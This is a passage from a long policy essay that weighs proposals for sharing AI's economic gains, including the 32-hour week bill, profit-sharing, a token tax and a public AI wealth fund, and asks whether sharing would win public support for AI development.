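| 3.5 years | 32 hours | $37.50 | 25% |

The office's AI tool would cover the second step, apart from the vendor's fee. Across the economy, output per hour would rise only about 7.5% in three and a half years at the latest annual rate of 2.1%. At the same weekly pay, labour costs per unit of output would then be about 16% higher than before the law. Volunteers in the four-day-week trials made up some of the difference by reorganising work, but the law would also apply to hospital wards and assembly lines. Employers object that a 32-hour week does not work in many industries, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported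 around the time of a 2024 Senate hearing.

An employer that kept everyone at 40 hours would owe eight hours of overtime at $56.25 an hour, bringing weekly pay to $1,650. Employers would also owe overtime after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve, so four ten-hour days would be expensive too.

The bill bars employers from cutting weekly pay or benefits because of the change, but it does not require raises. If an employer froze pay for three years while prices rose 3.8% a year, the worker's real pay would fall by about 11%. Someone hired after the change has no earlier pay for the bill to protect. Earlier reforms that cut working hours in France and Germany gave workers time off but created few new jobs, and this law would probably do the same.

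The 32-hour bill's larger weakness is that it covers only "nonexempt" employees, those whom overtime law already protects, according to the Office of Rep. Mark Takano's *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026). Most of them are paid by the hour. Salaried staff with managerial, professional or administrative duties can lose overtime protection once they earn more than $684 a week. Only 8% of full-time salaried workers now qualify for it because of their salary alone, down from nearly 63% in 1975, according to the Office of Rep. Mark Takano's *Takano, Adams, Sanders Reintroduce Restoring Overtime Pay Act* (2026), though others still qualify because of the work they do. The 32-hour bill would help payroll clerks and call-centre staff, but many programmers, lawyers and analysts, who are among the heaviest users of AI, would gain nothing. An employer could also move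 work from its clerks to exempt staff with AI tools, whose extra hours cost it nothing. Takano's separate overtime bill would narrow this gap, so the two bills belong together.

The sponsors' case rests on the gap between productivity and pay, but their wage figures conflict. Takano's office said wages had risen 33.7% since 1979, while *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, described wages as lower than they were 53 years ago. The two offices must be using different measures of pay. Eight unions and union federations, including the AFL-CIO and the United Auto Workers, have endorsed the bill.

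### Profit-sharing and company shares

France has required profit-sharing since 1967. Its formula avoids any argument about which machine or which worker produced the profit:

payment to staff = ½ × (profit after tax − 5% of the firm's equity) × (wages ÷ value added)

Shareholders keep a 5% return before staff get anything. Suppose the example office already earns exactly that return, pays 25% tax on profits, and pays out 60% of its value added in wages. If it cuts ten jobs, the extra $10,000 a week in profit becomes $7,500 after tax, and staff get half of 60% of that. This comes to $2,250 a week, or $25 for each of the 90 people who remain and nothing for the ten who left.

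In 1990 the French government lowered the size at which firms had to share profits from 100 employees to 50. *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms* (Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar, 2023) compared the newly covered firms with others. The labour share rose by 1.8 percentage points, lower-skilled workers' total pay went up, and neither investment nor productivity changed. This is the strongest evidence for any of the proposals here, because it shows pay rising under a general rule, with no union needed at each firm. The unchanged productivity also weakens the claim that sharing profits makes people work harder, and under the formula an employee who saved the office $100 would personally receive 25 cents.

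Before the change, many French firms had stayed just under 100 employees, so employers clearly saw a cost. Multinationals can also shrink the payment by moving profit abroad, for example by charging their French branch more for software. Hospitals and schools that make no profit have nothing to share.

Company shares are riskier for workers than cash. Kim and Ouimet (2014), in *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership*, studied share plans at US companies. Plans that gave staff less than 5% of the shares tended to raise pay and benefit other shareholders too, at least in companies of moderate size. Larger plans brought smaller gains on average, because companies often used them to save cash by replacing wages with shares. United Airlines employees accepted pay cuts in 1994 in return for 55% of the company, but its bankruptcy in 2002 made the shares nearly worthless. Shares are especially risky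 for workers threatened by AI, because if their company loses out to rivals with better AI, they could lose their jobs and the value of their shares in the same year.

### OpenAI's proposals

In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper on sharing the gains from AI systems that outperform the smartest humans. It suggests the 32-hour pilots, which would have to "hold output and service levels constant" according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week*, and higher taxes on top capital gains and corporate income. It also suggests "taxes related to automated labor", as quoted by Angelo (2026) in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*. Such a tax would bring back the measurement problem, because somebody would have to decide whether the ten jobs in the office were lost because of software, a reorganisation or weak sales.

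OpenAI's paper proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and pay the returns to every citizen. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that AI companies would supply part of the money, but according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI left policymakers and companies to work out the financing. The Decoder also quotes the paper's warning that gains could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

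OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published these ideas. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, links the timing to that sale and to rising competition. Goldman (2026) reported critics' charge that the proposals are a cover for "regulatory nihilism". In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000, along with credits for its own products. It has committed to very little. Still, by proposing higher taxes on its own returns, OpenAI makes it harder for other AI firms to call such taxes hostile to the industry.

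### Taxing tokens to pay for jobs

Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax AI companies to fund jobs. Casar argued in The American Prospect that the companies already have the records such a tax would need, because they bill large customers by the token, a unit of text that a model processes. While unemployment is at or below 5%, a company would pay the larger of 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes and 3% of its sales of AI services, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. The token-based calculation would also cover tokens that no customer pays for. Both rates would rise with unemployment. The money would go to states, cities, tribes, schools and non-profits to hire people for at least 30 hours a week in fields such as child care and housing.

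The tax would start at $60 a week for the example office, which pays its vendor $2,000 a week, and the vendor might add it to the bill. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) presents the tax as helping to offset the tax break for automating a job. But an employer that cuts ten workers earning $1,200 a week each also stops paying about $918 a week in payroll tax, which is about fifteen times the new tax.

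The tax also wouldn't pay for many jobs at its lowest rates. Each $100 billion of taxed sales would raise $3 billion, enough for 40,000 jobs at $75,000 each, including health cover. US employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI from January to November, and funding that many jobs would take about $356 billion of sales. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, accepts that the tax will raise little if AI replaces few workers, but argues that it will raise enough if AI replaces many. That holds only if displaced workers are counted as unemployed. The unemployment rate doesn't rise when a programmer takes a worse job in a shop, but it does rise in an ordinary recession.

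A tax on tokens also applies equally to an AI tutor and to software that replaces clerks. For open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves, the firm using the model pays the tax only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Tax inspectors would then have to judge the employer's motives, a question that also complicates US bargaining law.

The bill's sponsors include the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Public-sector and teachers' unions, whose members could fill some of the new jobs, also back it. Support extends to the industry as well. Osmonbekov reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, although it was against his economic interest.

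### A public stake in AI companies

A bill from Sanders would give the government part ownership of the AI industry through a sovereign wealth fund. Any AI company with yearly sales above $200 million would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares, according to Mollenkamp's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. The fund would pay dividends and support health care, education and housing. Sanders justifies the tax by saying that AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity", Thomson Reuters reports.

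If the fund held $1 trillion of shares and paid out 4% a year, each of about 340 million Americans would get roughly $118 a year. Paying everyone $1,000 at the same rate would take a fund of $8.5 trillion. Alaska's dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 because its oil fund, worth about $80 billion, serves fewer than 750,000 people. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* that the Alaskan dividend did not reduce employment overall, though more people worked part-time.

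Fortune (2026) objects that AI shares may fall and that owning them would not in itself make the companies pay for disruption. Investors would also fear a second "one-time" tax and might put less money into the next company. A government that depends on AI dividends would have a financial reason to regulate the industry lightly.

Taxes on AI companies also don't reach the gains kept by the employers that use AI. In the example office, the vendor receives $2,000 of the $12,000 saved on wages, and the employer keeps $10,000. Taxing the employer's part would require a general tax on profits or on investors' gains. ITEP, a tax-policy institute, favours reforms of this kind and notes that the US does not tax the growth in a shareholder's wealth until the shares are sold.

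### Speed, reach and a say over the work

| Proposal | When workers would first benefit | Who benefits | Must anyone measure AI's contribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO Act | Months after a workplace votes for a union | Workers who win a contract | Only if the contract shares AI savings |
| Standards board | A year or more for each industry | Everyone employed in the industry | No |
| 32-hour law | Six months after enactment, at the earliest | Hourly and some salaried workers | No |
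| Required profit-sharing | After the first year's accounts | Staff of profitable firms | No |
| Token tax | Over a year after enactment | People hired with the grants | Only for open-weight models |
| Wealth fund | Once its shares pay out | Everyone | No |

Most of the proposals would work without measuring the time AI saves, so most would give workers the same amount whether AI had saved their employer a great deal or nothing. Profit-sharing would track the gain most closely, and it could start soonest because an employer can adopt it without any law. The federal bills are much further from taking effect. They lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a new version would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. States can act sooner on industry standards.

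A public dividend reaches the ten people who lose their jobs in the example office, the young person whom the firm never hires, and the parent who is not looking for work. A contract between the office and its remaining 90 staff would pay them at most severance. But the dividend stays the same if the manager raises targets, records every call or picks a tool that makes more mistakes. It also cannot push employers towards AI that adds to workers' skills. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that minimum standards and collective bargaining do, drawing on a case study of Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company.

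*Strike while AI is hot*, a paper from the British centre-left think tank IPPR, tries to combine the two. A levy would build up a fund for all workers, and each could spend their share on union membership, training or legal help through a digital wallet. They would keep the wallet when they changed jobs or lost one to AI. If the levy came out of wages, though, workers would be paying for their own protection. Union members also have little say where an employer can refuse to talk, so IPPR wants laws that make employers disclose their use of AI and consult staff, or even negotiate with them, before introducing it.

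## Does sharing the gains win political support for AI development?

The case for sharing the gains from AI is political as well as economic. People judge AI partly by whether they expect to gain from it, the argument goes, and any share of the gains reaches them slowly, so support for AI falls and governments restrict its development. Someone who wants AI to advance quickly could back a wealth fund or a shorter week for this reason, without caring about fairness. The argument also depends on the often unstated assumption that people who receive a share will notice it, connect it with AI and think better of AI as a result.

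### Do people judge AI by what they expect to gain?

Few American workers expect workers to gain the most from AI. In a June 2026 Ipsos poll of 1,533 workers for Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), 51% thought that AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, and 6% thought that most or all of the benefits would go to workers. People with more education or higher incomes were more positive about AI. Among college graduates, 46% expected AI to improve their own jobs, compared with 19% of workers with a high-school education. In a poll reported in Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce*, 54% of voters in households with incomes of $100,000 or more had a favourable view of AI, compared with 43% of all voters.

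These gaps fit the premise, but high earners also differ in other ways. According to *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026), employees who use AI are more likely to hold good jobs already, and people who use AI tend to think better of it. In *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the most frequent users. The gap remained after allowing for income, education, age and party. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories and found that general optimism about science and technology predicted a favourable view of AI better than any other factor tested. That optimism might come from having gained from earlier technology, so the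 finding does not refute the premise, but it suggests that views of AI depend on much more than short-term changes in pay.

An experiment can separate the effect of expected gains from the effects of people's other characteristics. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) told about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States about a firm introducing labour-saving technology. One group saw versions in which prices, jobs and wages rose or fell by random amounts, and rated how fair the firm's decision was. Price cuts of 20% to 50% improved the ratings most. People also rated automation as fairer when it eliminated fewer jobs. Wage cuts lowered the ratings, but wage increases did not raise them.

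If people judge AI the same way, a raise for the remaining staff would do little for AI's reputation with everyone else. A job guarantee would do more, and lower prices would do the most. But AI is far from cutting prices by a fifth. If wages are 60% of the example office's sales, passing the whole $10,000 weekly gain to its customers would lower prices by 5%. The experiment also measured how fair people found one firm's decision, and people can approve of that decision while still wanting AI development to slow down.

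### What a cheque may not replace

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter valued their jobs mainly for pay and benefits. The others cared more about purpose, company or status, and these motives were spread evenly across income groups. Most said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it.

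Overall, workers who valued their jobs mainly for money were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on politics. But expecting AI to harm jobs in their own industry was linked to a larger increase in pessimism among workers with other motives. Jacobs takes this as a possible reason why welfare payments have not stopped workers displaced by technology from turning to populist parties. The survey's evidence consists of correlations and answers to a hypothetical offer. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey.

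Other polls also find that people prefer guaranteed jobs to guaranteed income. For *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,041 people in 64 countries to choose between a society with guaranteed jobs and shorter hours and one with a guaranteed income. Respondents preferred the society with jobs by 52% to 39%, though they came from an online panel and two-thirds were under 35. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that Americans prefer a jobs guarantee to a basic income.

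According to Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents think everyone should receive a direct financial benefit, and most groups' first choice is a payment funded by a tax on AI profits. But people can want the money and still oppose AI. A voter might support the tax because they expect AI to do harm, and still expect that harm after receiving the payment.

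### Has support fallen, and have governments acted?

The easiest part of the argument to accept is that people have received little so far, since Danish pay had hardly changed two years after ChatGPT came out. Support is falling by some measures but not others. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, about the same as in 2023. The share rose most among adults under 30, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. The share of them who expect AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5% in a year.

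The Annenberg surveys found no change between spring and summer 2026 in how many Americans expect AI to harm the country. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, rose from 49% to 61% among people asked about their own area. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. But *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that Americans would rather slow development than stop it.

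Opinion elsewhere is often more favourable. Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into 11 groups by their values, and the share favourable to AI ranged from 49% to 62% across the groups. ITIF, a think tank that favours faster adoption of technology, cites a survey showing substantially less support for data centres in the United States than in other countries. Stronger unions do not obviously explain the difference. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. About two-thirds expected AI to reduce jobs, with similar results in all three countries, although collective agreements cover a far larger share of workers in Germany than in the United States.

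Government restrictions have mainly targeted data centres. New York and Texas have paused permits for large ones, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) estimates that public opposition has stalled or blocked projects worth more than $100 billion. In Maine, legislators passed a statewide pause in spring 2026. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have stopped a $550 million plan to turn a closed mill into a data centre, but she signed a ban on state tax incentives for such projects, according to Athens Independent's *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*. The veto gives slight support to the idea that sharing the gains wins political support, since one town's expected gain kept development legal across the state.

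Public worry turns into restrictions on AI itself much less easily. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, about 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. While 43% said they would sign a petition, only about 3% did. Some respondents also saw an invented political statement about AI that was hopeful, gloomy or balanced. The gloomy statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, but politicising the issue made people less willing to sign a petition. This may explain why parties had avoided the subject. However, the survey predates the fights over data centres, and people may organise more readily against a building site than against software.

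Resistance can also slow AI adoption without any law. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,000 American and British managers. Those who read that AI displaces workers planned to adopt 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less of it, a large effect for a short text. Reading about productivity had no average effect. If managers hold back for their staff's sake, credible job guarantees might speed adoption, although the experiment did not test this.

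### Do offers of a share change minds?

Very few experiments have varied compensation or worker voice and then measured support for AI. The closest evidence concerns data centres, where developers can offer specific benefits to residents who might otherwise refuse a project.

For the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), University of Virginia researchers asked 2,642 Americans who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000. Among households earning over $150,000 it was $50,000, and 22% of all non-supporters would accept only more than $1 million. The question was hypothetical, so respondents lost nothing by naming a high price. Still, these amounts are very large compared with any likely dividend. A $1 trillion fund could pay each American $118 a year, which would take 85 years to add up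 to $10,000.

The kind of benefit developers offer may matter more than its value. thinc.blog's *Put Data Centers to Work* (2026) describes a survey in which 22% supported data centres that connect to the grid in the usual way and add part of the cost to household bills. Support rose to 43% if the centres had to cut their power use first in a shortage, and to 67% if developers paid for batteries to supply nearby homes and businesses. Focus groups were sceptical of cash payments. The post is an argument for the battery scheme, so its figures need checking against the original survey.

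Voters also prefer binding commitments. A Rainey Center poll found that 66% would require data-centre operators to sign community benefits agreements, contracts with local residents, before building. When asked about a voluntary industry pledge, 61% wanted Congress to make it law and only 15% thought it was sufficient.

Promises of jobs seem to be winning less support for data centres than they used to. Climate Power's *GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026) found that good local jobs were the most convincing reason to support a data centre. But in Virginia, support for tax breaks for data centres that create at least 1,000 jobs fell from 61% in 2023 to 37% in 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review. Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else, and a finished data centre employs far fewer people than its construction does.

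Local offers also don't reach most opponents. A survey reported by Fortune (2026) found that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one. The Virginia researchers compared reactions to data centres, landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants, and concluded that people judged the other three on their own merits but judged data centres by their opinion of the AI industry. If so, a battery or a rebate may win over a town without changing national opinion of AI.

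Studies of workplace AI mostly vary how threatened workers feel, without offering them a share of the gains. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others (2025) in which workers watched a language model do the main task of their own occupation. Watching it affected their support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. This complicates the argument that sharing the gains wins support, because it suggests that people who feel threatened change their views on restricting AI more readily than their views on sharing its proceeds. The registered experiment *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026) measured views on both redistribution and AI regulation in June 2026 but has yet to report results. A better test would randomly tell some workers that their employer had signed a job guarantee, others that it would pay a bonus from AI savings,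 and a third group nothing, then ask all of them how fast AI should develop.

### Trade, robots and votes

The idea that compensation wins consent is older than AI. The political scientist John Ruggie argued in 1982 that rich countries opened their markets to trade after the Second World War on the understanding that governments would protect their own people from the shocks, a bargain he called embedded liberalism. The economist Dani Rodrik later compared more than 100 countries and found that those more open to trade tend to have larger governments. This is consistent with Ruggie's argument, but the correlation cannot show that voters would have rejected trade without the spending.

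Yotam Margalit's *Costly Jobs* (2011) is a closer test. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme created in 1962, offered retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs to imports. Margalit used its records to measure trade-related job losses across the country over eight years, and compared them with changes in the president's share of the vote. The president's party lost more votes from these job losses than from others. Between 1996 and 2004, the loss of votes was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for help.

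That is the best evidence for the political argument, though it has two limits. Places where more workers got help may also have had stronger unions or more active local officials, and these could have affected votes directly. The study also measured anger at the president, and voters might forgive a president without becoming more supportive of imports. The programme's authority to approve new workers lapsed in July 2022, although the imports continued. Governments and companies have most reason to promise compensation before a trade deal or a technology arrives, while they still need people's agreement. Afterwards the losers have less to bargain with. Workers who teach an AI system to do their jobs face the same difficulty.

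Robots have affected votes even in western Europe, where welfare is generous. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 countries there between 1999 and 2015. To separate the effect of robots from workers' job choices, they predicted each person's exposure to robots from the occupations that similar people had held before robots spread. The more exposed people were more likely to support the radical right. Existing welfare had not prevented this shift, although the shift might have been larger without it.

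Gains from new technology can also win votes. Magistro and colleagues cite a study by Gallego and others of British workers from 1997 to 2017, in which new technology benefited people with middle and high levels of education. Those who benefited voted more often and became more likely to support the governing party. Early evidence on AI resembles this study more than the robot studies. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* links exposure to AI in western Europe with support for the mainstream right. Office workers may vote differently if they start losing their jobs to AI.

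Telling people about automation has had little effect on their politics. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang ran three experiments that convinced American workers that automation threatened jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) likewise found that a story about automation did not raise Americans' support for government intervention. In a later study, Zhang and Anil Menon told some of 2,440 Americans that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but barely changed their views on safety nets, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

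The three studies tested only warnings, so they do not show what would happen if people's pay rose or their working week got shorter. They do suggest that a company cannot expect much political support from announcing that everyone will gain.

### What organised groups want

Unions have more influence over legislators than unorganised workers do, and their members' prospects differ. The Ipsos, Gallup and Annenberg write-ups give no separate figures for union members, so the unions' positions are a better guide. The table draws mainly on *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025).

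| Organisation | What AI means for its members | What it has sought |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical workers (IBEW) | Work building data centres and power supply | Growth in membership |
| Teamsters, who include truck drivers | Driverless trucks could replace them | Laws requiring a human in the truck |
| American Federation of Teachers | New tools in classrooms | $23 million of AI training, paid for by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic |
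| AFL-CIO | Gains for some members and losses for others | Safety rules and a say for workers in how employers use AI |

The electrical workers' president, Kenneth Cooper, called the boom in AI and electricity a "historic opportunity" for the union. ITIF counted 119,900 jobs created through AI data centres against 12,700 lost to AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). The comparison dates from December 2025, and employers have since attributed many more cuts to AI. Most construction jobs also end once the building is finished. But while the work lasts, construction workers receive their share of AI spending as ordinary wages, without a formula or a fund, and their union has become an ally of development.

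Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, said the union does not oppose technology that creates jobs, but will fight systems meant only to eliminate labour costs when workers get no share of the gains. However, the union's California bills would have required a driver in every truck, leaving little of the saving to share. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them twice, and Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025. Pacific dockworkers were paid to give up their work rules in 1960 because employers needed their agreement. Trucking companies so far have not needed the Teamsters' agreement, because governors have blocked the laws that would have given the union bargaining power.

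The AFL-CIO's programme focuses more on control than on money. A poll reported in People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* found that 85% want workers to have a say in how employers design workplace technology, and 92% want guardrails against its misuse. The federation paid for the poll, and both ideas are easy to agree with. The poll also didn't measure whether having a say would make people more willing to see AI advance.

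Senator Bernie Sanders wants both to share the gains from AI and to limit the technology. Besides the 32-hour bill and the public stake in AI companies, he introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, Reason magazine reported in November. Casar also sponsored the token tax. Neither legislator offers to let development continue in exchange for sharing the gains, so a company that agreed to the tax or the shorter week would still face the ban.

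### Worries that money does not answer

In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the workforce. Sharing the gains addresses only the concern about workers. In the Annenberg survey, people were most pessimistic about AI's effect on privacy, then children's safety online, then jobs, and higher pay would not make chatbots safer for children.

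People also oppose data centres for other reasons. The words opponents used most in the Virginia study were water, resources and environment, while supporters talked about jobs, community and the future. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 59% of respondents said higher energy or water prices would be on their minds and 50% said the environment, compared with 27% for jobs. Developers can meet some of these concerns by paying for cleaner power or quieter equipment, but this reduces harm without changing how AI's gains are divided.

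Many people would also doubt a promise to share. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and 78% thought they were trying to give themselves more power. Only 27% told Gallup they trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. Most of the Collective Intelligence Project's respondents (56%) also distrusted their government, and respondents' most common worry about an AI wealth fund was corruption.

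The essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that AI companies cannot settle the matter by volunteering to redistribute, because those affected usually have to extract a social contract from the powerful. On this view, a contract won by a union and enforceable by an arbitrator would be more believable than a larger sum promised in a policy paper, but most workers have no union to win them such a contract.

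People who think that AI development itself is dangerous object more fundamentally that a dividend does not reduce the risk of advanced AI escaping human control. It may even increase that risk, by giving millions of voters a reason to keep the payments coming and to distrust anyone who proposes a pause. Eric Hoffer objected in 1960 that one generation of dockworkers had no right to sell conditions it had inherited. By similar reasoning, a country that accepts money for a worldwide risk is selling other people's safety along with its own. People who hold this view can still want the gains shared, as Sanders does, but they would not want sharing to decide whether development goes ahead.

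Supporters of faster development can reply that people often accept risk for reward, as miners do, although miners can quit and the public can't opt out of AI's risks in the same way. Supporters can also point to AI's benefits in medicine, the only one of Annenberg's 13 areas where more people expected good than harm.

### The case for sharing whatever the polls do

Many advocates would say that the case for sharing the gains shouldn't depend on whether it wins political support. If workers or the public are owed part of the gain, they are owed it even if they still dislike AI, and a company that pays only to win support can stop once it has it. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 46% thought the benefits should be spread widely because the technology draws on what humanity has learned. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% as payment for personal data.

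Each reason supports a different claim. If the debt is for shared knowledge, it is owed to everyone, which favours a public fund or a tax over a raise for the 90 people who still work in the example office. Compensation is owed first to the ten who left. Staff whose records and explanations trained the system have their own claim on the employer, which a union could pursue in its next contract. None of these reasons determines how large the share should be. An employer can also argue that it already pays wages for the work and taxes for the schools and research behind the knowledge, and that it took the risk of buying a tool that might have saved nothing.
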